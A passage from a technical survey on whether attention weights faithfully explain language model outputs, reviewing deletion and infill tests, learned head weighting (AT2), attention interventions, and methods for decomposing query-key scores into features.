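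Most of these experiments used recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer. The main exceptions are the identifiability results and Pruthi and colleagues' work with BERT. Jain and Wiegreffe no longer consider attention very useful for explaining individual predictions on the tasks researchers now care about. They see more promise in using it to study the general mechanisms of transformers.

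## What happens when attention is tested in language models

A researcher can easily remove words from a language model's prompt, or alter the attention scores inside the model, and record how the output changes. If attention weights explain the output, they should predict these changes. The 2019 dispute involved similar tests on recurrent classifiers. Researchers have since run them on transformers that generate text, and the results depend a good deal on how they carry out the tests.

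### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions. One is *agreement*, which means that the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention. Write $\Delta\ell$ for the observed change in an output token's score, and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ for the change predicted from the explanation alone. Agreement requires

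$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

for a given tolerance $\xi$. The other condition is *validity*, which means that the model's training included altered inputs of the kind that the intervention produces.

Attention weights can't meet the first condition in this strict form, because no rule converts a weight of 0.3 into a change in an output score. Most tests of attention therefore use a weaker version, which only requires words with higher weights to have larger effects on the output.

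Validity is harder to satisfy because, as Bastings and Filippova acknowledged, blanking out words produces text unlike the training data. The model may then change its answer because the text is odd rather than because information is missing.

Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, which designed its own model, Steerling-8B, around these conditions. Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens, so a prompt with a masked word resembles its training inputs. An ordinary language model learns only to predict the next token and isn't trained on such prompts. The company has an obvious interest in a standard that its own model meets and most others fail, but the problem with unnatural inputs is real.

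### Removing words and comparing with random choices

A deletion test can remove the highest-ranked words and measure how much worse the prediction gets, or keep only those words and measure how much of the prediction remains. ERASER, a benchmark from 2020, made both measurements standard. But its raw scores are hard to interpret because deleting almost any words makes the output worse, so an explanation can score high even if randomly chosen words would have scored just as well.

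Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, add the missing comparison. They illustrate it with "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. Suppose that the model attends most to "gorgeous" and "seductive". Those two words alone give a score of 0.72, and an empty text gives 0.50, so the share of the signal that survives is

$$\frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} \approx 0.79$$

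The test then repeats the calculation for 50 random sets with the same number of words. If the attended words preserve more of the signal than 46 of the 50 random sets, attention has a win rate of 92%. A rate of 50% would mean that the attended words did no better than chance.

Basu and Chakraborty also use *retrieval infill*, which keeps the text at its original length by replacing the other words instead of deleting them. The replacements are tokens from other texts in the same collection, after filtering out those that give away the answer. In the example, infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an" and a score of 0.61. The surviving share falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%, although the explanation hasn't changed.

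They ran both versions on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, keeping the top 20% of tokens by attention, averaged over all heads and layers. The texts, 500 from each collection, were single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), whole reviews (IMDB), pairs of sentences where the model judges whether one follows from the other (e-SNLI), and news items to sort by topic (AG News). The table gives attention's win rates in per cent, with deletion first and infill second:

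| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
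| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty treat rates above 55% as positive evidence. Attention exceeds 55% in 19 of the 28 combinations with deletion, in 16 with infill, and in 15 with both methods. So averaged attention often picks out words that matter more than random ones, but not reliably across models and tasks. GPT-2's most attended words do better than random words on short sentences with deletion, but only barely with infill. On whole reviews, they do worse than random words with either method.

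Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI has the largest gap, with a rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under infill. A researcher who tried only one method would therefore call its attention faithful or misleading depending on which one they chose. Neither method satisfies the validity condition. Basu and Chakraborty present infill as the more natural of the two, but it can produce unnatural text such as "gorgeous a seductive an". On whole reviews, infill gives higher rates than deletion for four of the seven models, perhaps because deletion cuts a long review to a fifth of its length. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both and trusting the result where the two agree, as they do for Qwen on e-SNLI. This is sensible, but two unnatural tests could also agree because they distort the model in similar ways.

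A smaller experiment shows how much the choice of method can change the result. On 100 SST-2 sentences, attention in GPT-2 had a win rate of 59.8% when the other words were deleted, but 12.9% when they were replaced with a marker for an unknown word and 13.4% when they were replaced with padding. The explanation from attention was the same in all three cases. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that masking makes models of this type produce degenerate output. Five differently worded prompts for the same SST-2 task also gave GPT-2 win rates between 43.4% and 72.7%.

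A high win rate also doesn't mean the model reasoned well. With one prompt for e-SNLI, attention in GPT-2 had a win rate of 95.5%, but the model got only 31% of the answers right, about the same as guessing among three options.

Gradients did worse than attention in this evaluation. With deletion, attention had the higher win rate in 25 of the 28 combinations. The two methods together had 18 win rates below 50%, and 14 of those were for gradients. Gradients also sometimes ranked an opening "a" above the adjectives. These results count against simply replacing attention with gradients, though Basu and Chakraborty didn't test integrated gradients, a more elaborate version, on the larger models because of how much memory it needs.

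The e-SNLI dataset includes the words that people marked as reasons for each answer. Basu and Chakraborty measured how much those words overlapped with the ones they identified using attention or gradients in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral. The overlap had almost no correlation with the win rate (between −0.02 and 0.03), though with 350 to 500 texts per comparison, they could easily have missed a correlation below about 0.14. The result is still direct evidence for Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that agreement with human judgement measures plausibility and not faithfulness.

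### Why a weight has no sign

Removing a heavily weighted word can make a model more confident in its prediction. An attention map cannot show when this will happen, because the softmax makes every weight positive, whether the word supports the prediction or counts against it.

The three-token classifier from the previous section shows this. Its tokens have scores of 3, 3 and −1 for the positive class. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 1.0 and the predicted probability of the positive class is 0.73. The third token has the largest weight, but it is the only one that lowers this probability. Erasing it and rescaling the other two weights raises the probability to 0.95.

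In a language model, the sign of a head's contribution also depends on which output one wants to explain. A head might raise the score of "Paris" and lower that of "Lyon" with the same attention weights.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. For each input, they removed the part with the largest score and counted a violation if the model's confidence in its answer moved opposite to the direction the score implied. For raw attention, a violation means the confidence went up. They averaged over three ways of removing a part. The first two columns below cover recurrent and convolutional text classifiers, and the third covers models that answer questions about images, some of which are transformers.

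| Score for each part | Yelp reviews | AG News | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

The gradient here is of the output with respect to the attention weight, so multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the output would change if the weight were zero. This product can be negative.

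Liu and colleagues attribute raw attention's violations mostly to its lack of a sign, which would show the direction of an effect. Their figures suggest that raw weights also leave out how strongly the model responds. The score in the third row has no sign either, yet it has far fewer violations than raw attention and slightly fewer than the score that adds only the sign. A likely reason is that removing a part with hardly any effect moves the confidence up or down roughly at random, so a score that picks out parts with large effects will have fewer violations even if it is always positive.

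### Learning which heads to trust

Basu and Chakraborty average attention over every head, which gives a head that copies facts from the prompt the same weight as one that attends almost entirely to a sink. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show how heads differ, using a passage about an American football game and a question about the length of a player's shortest field goal. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, one head attends strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the model's answer. Two others attend to apparently unrelated parts of the passage.

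Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient for each head. For a source $s$, which can be a token or a sentence of the prompt, the score is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\text{heads}} \theta_{h}\, a_{h}(s)$$

where $a_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response, and $\theta_h$ is the head's coefficient. Suppose that one head gives weights of 0.6 and 0.1 to two sentences, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. A plain average favours the second sentence, by 0.45 to 0.35. If the coefficients are 1 and 0.1, the first sentence has the higher score, 0.61 against 0.18. Coefficients can also be negative, which gives the scores a sign, although a particular head's sign is then the same for every prompt.

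Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients from interventions. They block attention to a random half or so of the sources, in every head and layer, and record how probable the original response still is. They do this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and choose coefficients so that the summed scores of the unblocked sources correlate with those probabilities. Training takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but is needed only once per model. Explaining a new response then takes less than half the time of one run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

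They evaluated the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which answered questions or summarised news from a supplied text. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and traced its answers to steps in that reasoning. They measured how far the probability of a response fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources. They also measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities over many random removals, which is a weaker test than comparing the values because it compares only their order.

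AT2 was tested against average attention, the size of the gradient at each source, and a separate linear model fitted to each response using 32 to 256 removals. It consistently outperformed the first two and came close to the linear model when that model used a substantial number of removals. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention performed poorly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as ones learned from the task itself.

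Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to select passages for HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine information from two passages supplied among several irrelevant ones. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. This improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by a linear model fitted from 32 removals.

AT2's results are the best evidence that attention weights can indicate what a language model used. The weights contain enough information to predict the effect of blocking sources in a prompt, but only after a large number of interventions have established which heads to rely on, so the weights don't explain the output unaided. AT2 is also both trained and judged on the effects of blocking sources. An ordinary model isn't trained on prompts with half the sources blocked, and if its response to them is unrepresentative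 of its normal behaviour, AT2 will learn to predict that response.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the approach to models that reason about images. The method averages each head's attention from a stretch of the model's text to a region of the picture, which gives 1,152 weights in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. A learned estimator uses these weights to predict the effect of blocking that region.

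### Raising attention on purpose

Removing text changes many things at once, so a more targeted test leaves the text alone and adds a number to chosen attention scores. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did this for function words, by which they mean articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They had proposed that each of these words carries context a little further through a sentence. If so, and if attention does the carrying, more attention to function words should help the model use earlier text.

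One experiment added the same bias to the attention score of every function word, in every head and layer, before the softmax. The largest bias tested was 2, which multiplies a function word's exponentiated score by $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

| Model | Parameters | Seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | None |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 2 | None |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 worse at longer ones, about zero overall |
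| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |

Here a seed is one random draw of test texts, and the distances run from 5 to 95 tokens. The points are percentage points of "degradation", which Dangal and Shakya define for attention but not for predictions, so it is hard to say how much a 5-point change matters.

They checked that the bias had moved attention and found that the average weight on function words rose by 16% to 24%, which is surprisingly little. In a head that gave function words 10% of its weight, a bias of 2 should raise their share to 45%. The same bias would raise their share by about a fifth if they already held about 80% of the weight. They also made this check only at a distance of 5 tokens. They acknowledge that attention sinks might have absorbed the bias at longer distances, where the lack of benefit matters most for their argument.

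Even if attention did move as intended, these models had never run with such a bias, so the intervention isn't valid in Madsen and colleagues' sense. The bias also affected heads unrelated to function words and reduced the weight on all other positions. Other heads can sometimes compensate for a change. The experiment is good evidence that giving function words more attention everywhere doesn't help these small models, but it can't show whether the weights of particular heads matter. The evidence of harm to LLaMA-3.2-3B comes from two seeds.

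Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does without causing it, and support this with a test of recall. Each text contained four facts about invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. With 80 tokens between the fact and the question, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials, and its average attention was 82% lower than at 5 tokens. LLaMA-3.2-1B succeeded in 58.5% of trials with attention 90% lower, and GPT-2 in 10% with attention 92% lower.

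OPT's lead over LLaMA is what attention would predict, though they describe it as the opposite. The less attention a model lost, the more it recalled. Three models prove little either way, especially as GPT-2 is about a tenth of the size of the others. A better argument for their view is that OPT's recall rose from 36% to 84% when the fact was moved from 10 tokens away to 80, while its attention fell. But moving the fact also changed the spacing between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

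They suggest that function words help through the information in their vectors rather than through the attention they receive. They cite as evidence an experiment in which inserting commas between clauses reduced GPT-2's accuracy about a quarter as much as inserting random words did. The random words went into random places, so they would probably have done more damage anyway.

### Similar attention, different outcomes

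Researchers can also compare attention weights between cases where a model succeeds and where it fails. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responds to instructions such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'", using 2,500 questions with one-word answers. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when that word was an unlikely answer to begin with, and in 44% when it was a very likely one.

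The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. Among the questions with a very likely answer, the average weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. These results don't support the idea that naming the word draws the model's attention to it and so makes it harder to avoid, though a heat map of a single failure would have made that idea look convincing. The first version of the paper had classified failures without checking how common the same signs were in successes, and the corrected version drops attention as an explanation.

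Rana found clearer differences in the output of the last layers. For the same questions, the final layer's MLP raised the forbidden word's score by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while its attention heads lowered the score by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The heads therefore lowered the score about 50% more in successes, even though attention to the instruction was nearly identical in the two groups. This is what one would expect if much of the difference lies in the vectors that the attention weights multiply.

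To test these layers, Rana ran each question with and without the instruction. He then copied the residual stream from the run without the instruction into the run with it, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. In successes, this raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.38, because it removed the effect of the instruction. In failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the instruction had been making the word more likely. Replacing only one layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10. This intervention is less artificial than deleting most of a text, because the replacement vectors come from the model's own computation, but the model would never combine the two runs in ordinary use.

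The study covers one model, and its attention figures are again averages over heads, which could hide a few heads whose weights do differ between success and failure. Rana leaves experiments on individual heads to future work.

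## Finding the features that queries and keys match

The interventions described so far don't show why a head gave a position its weight. The weight doesn't show this either, because it is a single number that reflects every match between the query and the key. Since 2024, several groups have tried to split the attention score into parts and identify the feature or direction behind each one.

### Multiplying out the score

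Kamath and colleagues start from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers label each feature from the texts in which it is strongest, and these labels can be wrong. With one autoencoder per layer, the vector at position $i$ becomes

$$x_i = \sum_a z_{ia}\,\phi_a + \beta + e_i$$

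Here $\phi_a$ is the direction of feature $a$ and $z_{ia}$ is its strength at position $i$, which is zero for most features. The bias $\beta$ is the same at every position, and the error $e_i$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Substituting this sum for both vectors in the attention score and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big[\sum_{a,c} z_{ia}\,z_{jc}\;\phi_a^{\top}W_{QK}\,\phi_c \;+\; \sum_a z_{ia}\,\phi_a^{\top}W_{QK}(\beta+e_j) \;+\; \sum_c z_{jc}\,(\beta+e_i)^{\top}W_{QK}\,\phi_c \;+\; (\beta+e_i)^{\top}W_{QK}(\beta+e_j)\Big]$$

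Each term in the first sum pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position. A term is large when both features are strong and the head's QK circuit matches their directions. The terms add up exactly to the score because the score is a plain product of the two vectors. If the model normalises its vectors first, the method replaces that step with a linear approximation. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown a QK attribution and list its terms by size.

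One of their prompts is "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, completes with "Sue". They found two matches between the last "Mary" and the earlier "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after *Mary*" feature in the key, and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in the query matched the same feature in the key. The table uses invented numbers to show how such matches could produce an attention score. The strength of each feature is in brackets, and the QK circuit multiplies each matching pair by 1, after scaling.

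| Query at the last "Mary" | Key: token after "Mary" (1.5) | Key: name of an aunt or uncle (2) | Key: bias and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | 0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Bias and error | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The nine terms sum to a score of 6, and two of them account for 5. In Haiku, Kamath and colleagues likewise saw no strong cross terms, such as "Mary" matching "name of an aunt or uncle". They did find that the query-side bias matched general name features in the key, so these heads seem likely to attend to names whatever the query contains. They call even this account a dramatic oversimplification, because several other kinds of match contributed to the same scores.

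### Changing the match in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A large model has many heads, and most of them matter little to any one prediction. To choose which ones to explain, Kamath and colleagues compute *head loadings*. Suppose that feature $a$ at position $j$ strengthens feature $c$ at position $i$ in the next layer. The part of this influence that passes through one head is

$$z_{ja}\,z_{ic}\,\big(\phi_c^{\top}\,W_{OV}\,\phi_a\big)\,A_{ij}$$

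A head therefore has a large loading only if it attends to position $j$ and its OV circuit turns the first feature into the second. Between distant layers, influence could pass through chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Using an autoencoder at every layer avoids this, because each step then crosses only one attention layer. But influence through the MLPs is then no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the exact prompt studied.

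The group's earlier method treated attention patterns as fixed. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it showed only that Haiku predicted "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally". The QK attributions show that the responsible heads look both for any name and for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the vector at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compare queries with keys, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts.

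They had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending, others in later layers take over. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many changes were enough, which supports this explanation.

This is a looser form of induction than in the two-layer models, where heads matched the identity of a token. In the first step, the heads that carry information about "Aunt" to "Sally" get their scores mostly from a "first name" feature in the query and a "title before a name" feature in the key, not from position alone. If a text contained several titled names, something else would have to select the nearest one. The group left the role of position for later work.

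The attributions also helped explain how the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where option B was 1945. The heads that retrieved "B" matched "correct answer" features in the keys. Part of the match came from the query-side bias, so these heads always tend to attend to correct answers. Features for answering a multiple-choice question strengthened this tendency. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features in the keys of option B, and in further runs they also added these features to the keys of option A or C. They report that the experiments confirmed the mechanism.

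In another test, Haiku completed the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". Suppressing "opposite" features in the queries of the relevant heads made it repeat "petit" or predict near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

In the most informative case, Haiku answers "Yes" to the question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". In both prompts, features at "banana" fed into the features behind the answer, but these inputs didn't explain why the answers differed. The difference was in which heads carried the information. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and discordance heads did so when they didn't. Matches between "yellow" and "banana" features raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered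 the discordance heads' scores, while matches between "red" and "banana" features did the reverse.

Kamath and colleagues then kept the "yellow" prompt but changed the queries of these heads, weakening one "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took a stronger change than turning "Yes" into "No", perhaps because several checks must all succeed before the model accepts a statement.

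The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". In this case the queries contained a feature for numbers that rise in steps of 5, and the group found no clear sign that Haiku had first calculated the sum and then compared it. In a further check that didn't depend on the autoencoders, the eigenvalues of the QK matrix tended to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads, as expected if the former detect agreement and the latter disagreement.

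These experiments are more direct than blanking out words, because they alter one proposed cause of the attention and leave the text unchanged. But they cover only a few prompts, and the group describes them as first attempts at applying the method.

### Cancellation and competition

The terms of a QK attribution add up to the score, but the weight also depends on the scores of other positions. Suppose that in the "Aunt Mary Sue" example only three positions compete for the attention of the last "Mary":

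| Part of the score | "Sue" | First "Mary" | "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" with "token after *Mary*" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Aunt's name with aunt's name | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Attention weight | 0.947 | 0.047 | 0.006 |

The third row has no effect on the weights because it is the same for all three positions. The term $x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,\beta$ always cancels in the same way, because the key-side bias is the same at every position and so the term adds the same amount to every score for a given query. The query-side bias can affect where the head attends, because it is combined with different features at each key. This is how a head can attend more to names or correct answers whatever the query.

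The second row shows the effect of competition. The match on aunts' names contributes a third of the score for "Sue", but it adds the same amount to the score for the first "Mary", so it doesn't separate "Sue" from its closest competitor. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method gives the terms at every position, including negative terms, but someone still has to search them for those that kept the head from attending elsewhere.

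Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, deal with both effects by changing the quantity to be explained. On the accompanying poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they define *relative attention* as a position's score minus the average score of the others. With $n$ unmasked positions, this is

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{l \ne j} s_{il}$$

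Any term that is equal at all positions cancels. The formula is linear, so it splits into the same parts as the score. For "Sue" it gives $6 - 2 = 4$, of which 3 come from the "Mary" match, 1 from the match on aunts' names and 0 from everything else. The match on aunts' names now contributes half as much as before, because one of the two competitors also has it.

A position that receives more than an equal share of the weight always has positive relative attention. If its weight is above $1/n$, the exponential of its score exceeds the average exponential, which is at least as large as the exponential of the average score, so its score is above average. The reverse doesn't hold. With scores of 2, 4 and −3, the first position has a relative attention of 1.5 because the other two scores average 0.5, but its weight is only 0.12 because the second position receives most of the weight.

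The same averaging makes relative attention an imprecise guide to the effect of removing a match. By this measure, the "Mary" match in the example is three times as important as the match on aunts' names. But removing the "Mary" match cuts the weight on "Sue" from 0.947 to 0.468, while removing the other cuts it only to 0.909, about one-thirteenth as large a drop.

Relative attention also doesn't help with rotary encoding, which can make the same pair of features contribute a lot at one distance and little at another. The features in the stream don't account for this difference. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for plain attention but expect it to extend to the common variants.

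The error terms can hide causes altogether, because they contribute to the sum but have no label. They can also block the next step, explaining how a matched feature came to be at its position. For the question about the war, Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" feature back to features for 1945 as the end of the war and for "end of World War II" in the question. Error terms obscured the inputs from other positions, so the researchers could trace it no further. They could explain why the heads chose option B, but only roughly how the model had recognised it as correct.

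### Directions taken from the QK matrix

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, had already proposed a way to split the score without an autoencoder. They use the singular value decomposition, a standard method for writing a matrix as a sum of simple ones:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{m=1}^{d_k} \sigma_m\, p_m\, r_m^{\top} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{m=1}^{d_k} \sigma_m\,(p_m\cdot x_i)\,(r_m\cdot x_j)$$

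The vectors $p_m$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the vectors $r_m$. Both sets are called singular vectors, and the factors $\sigma_m$, which are never negative, are called singular values. Each term measures how far the query position's vector points along $p_m$ and the key position's vector along $r_m$. The sum is exact, and it has at most 64 terms for a head whose queries have 64 entries. The directions come from the combined matrix, so they don't depend on the arbitrary coordinates of queries and keys.

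Franco and Crovella tested this on GPT-2 small with 256 prompts for a task called indirect object identification, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". For each case where a head gave more than half its weight to one token other than the first, they set aside the largest group of terms whose sum was zero or less and treated the rest as the signal. Usually 20 terms or fewer remained, and often only two or three. A head that attends to the previous token relied mainly on one direction, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, as expected, since it has to compare whole token identities. Few terms remained on ordinary text unrelated to the task, too.

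This rule can make a score look simpler than it is. If the terms are 5, 3 and −3, it keeps only the 5 and omits a sizeable match and an equally sizeable mismatch that the head also computed. The interventions are better evidence. Franco and Crovella removed only the part of an earlier head's output that lay along a later head's signal directions. This almost always reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", and adding the same part a second time increased it. The changes were tiny, and the vectors before and after generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

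In their 2025 paper, Franco and Crovella split relative attention instead of the raw score. Whenever a head attended to a token, they looked for the smallest set of directions, and of earlier components writing along them, whose removal would have stopped the head from attending there. They report that this method can trace a prompt's circuit, the components that together produce a behaviour, from a single run of the model. They also identified signals in GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-2 2B that are responsible for attention sinks.

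Singular vectors are computed from the weights and need not correspond to features the model uses. For example, they are perpendicular even when the features are not. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when the two coincide. They trained a small network with 20 known features in 10 dimensions and one attention head, which had to attend when one chosen feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two features. When they used 20 such pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions, every feature in those pairs lined up with its own singular vector.

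They also proved that in the one-pair case, the singular vectors are the two features after a correction for how all the features are spread through the space. If the features are spread evenly, the singular vectors align exactly with the two features. GPT-2's features are spread unevenly, but when the researchers made the toy features about as uneven, the average cosine similarity between feature and singular vector stayed above 0.75. When a head has more features of interest than dimensions, some of them must share a singular vector.

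In real models, nobody knows the true features, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction of the theory. If singular vectors align with features, and only a few features cause a head to attend somewhere, a few terms should account for most of its relative attention. In Pythia-160M, a small model with published training checkpoints, the number of terms needed fell during training and typically ended between one and four. The pattern disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values, so a few dominant values can't explain it. The most important terms often had some of the smallest singular values. These results fit the theory, but a head could also have a sparse decomposition in directions that mix several features.

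*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) replaced relative attention with the actual attention weight. Its method, ACC++, treats each pair of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate cause. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the weight, then removes them one at a time in that order, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. It would therefore detect that the "Mary" match in the example matters about thirteen times as much as the match on aunts' names. For indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, the average traced circuit shrank from 7,086 connections to 215, and most signals used a single direction.

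In GPT-2 small, the same head in the tenth layer retrieves the right name whichever order the two names come in, but the smaller circuits show that it uses different signals for each order, which attention maps would miss. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head responds to a signal at "Kelly" that the automatic labelling describes as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, this signal can't identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The multilingual model mGPT likewise reused components across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but often not the signals between them. A language model both writes these signal descriptions and rates their quality, and 63% passed a statistical test in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

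ACC++ handles rotary encoding by rotating the vectors before they reach a single fixed QK matrix. This gives the correct scores and requires only one decomposition per head. But because the vectors are rotated, each singular direction corresponds to a different direction in the residual stream at each position. The method also relies on a rule-of-thumb threshold, and its trace stops when a signal comes from an MLP.

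*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* extends the labelling to what heads write as well as where they attend. The 2026 paper takes the top three singular vectors on the query, key, value and output sides of every head and treats each vector's two opposite directions as separate features, so a model with 512 heads has 12,288 features to label. The top three may leave out directions that matter for a particular prompt, since the largest contributions to relative attention in Pythia often came from directions with small singular values.

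### Starting from a chosen feature

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, begin with a feature that they expect a head to use and look for where its queries and keys encode it. For each query, they collect one set of keys that match it on that feature and another set that don't, keeping everything else the same as far as possible. They then average the products of queries and keys in each set and subtract:

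$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top} \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

Whatever is common to both sets cancels in $\Delta C$. Its singular vectors give the directions that encode the feature in queries and in keys, and the number of large singular values gives the number of dimensions the feature occupies.

In a toy task with two known features, the method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When Lee and colleagues swapped the recovered parts of two keys in such a head, all of its attention moved from one position to the other. When the features needed more dimensions than the head had, the head compressed them into overlapping directions and the method no longer separated them.

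In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as the fruits. Each of five categories occupied one dimension. Exchanging the keys' components along these dimensions moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, much more effectively than exchanging components along random ones. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads must also use something that the five dimensions don't capture.

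In a second task, each prompt stated which of nine boxes held each object, and the model had to answer a question such as "Which box is the jam in?". A head can find the box by the object's identity or by its place in the order. Lee and colleagues found directions for both, usually two or three for order and nine or ten for identity. Swapping both components between two boxes' keys moved most of the attention to the other box, and swapping only one moved some of it.

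Because the score is linear in the query, they could also divide it into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the head partly matched the wrong box on order and another wrong box on identity, errors that would not have been visible in the final weights. The sizes of the parts are less reliable than the interventions. If the two sets of directions overlap, the overlap is counted toward whichever set comes first in the calculation. The division also relies on right angles between query vectors, and those angles depend on the arbitrary coordinates of queries and keys, even with rotary encoding.

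The main limitation of the contrastive method, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can only locate features a researcher has already defined. Sparse autoencoders and singular vectors can suggest features that nobody had thought of.

### Training attention to be sparse

All of these methods become laborious when dozens of heads contribute to one effect. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead. They added a gate to every link between two positions:

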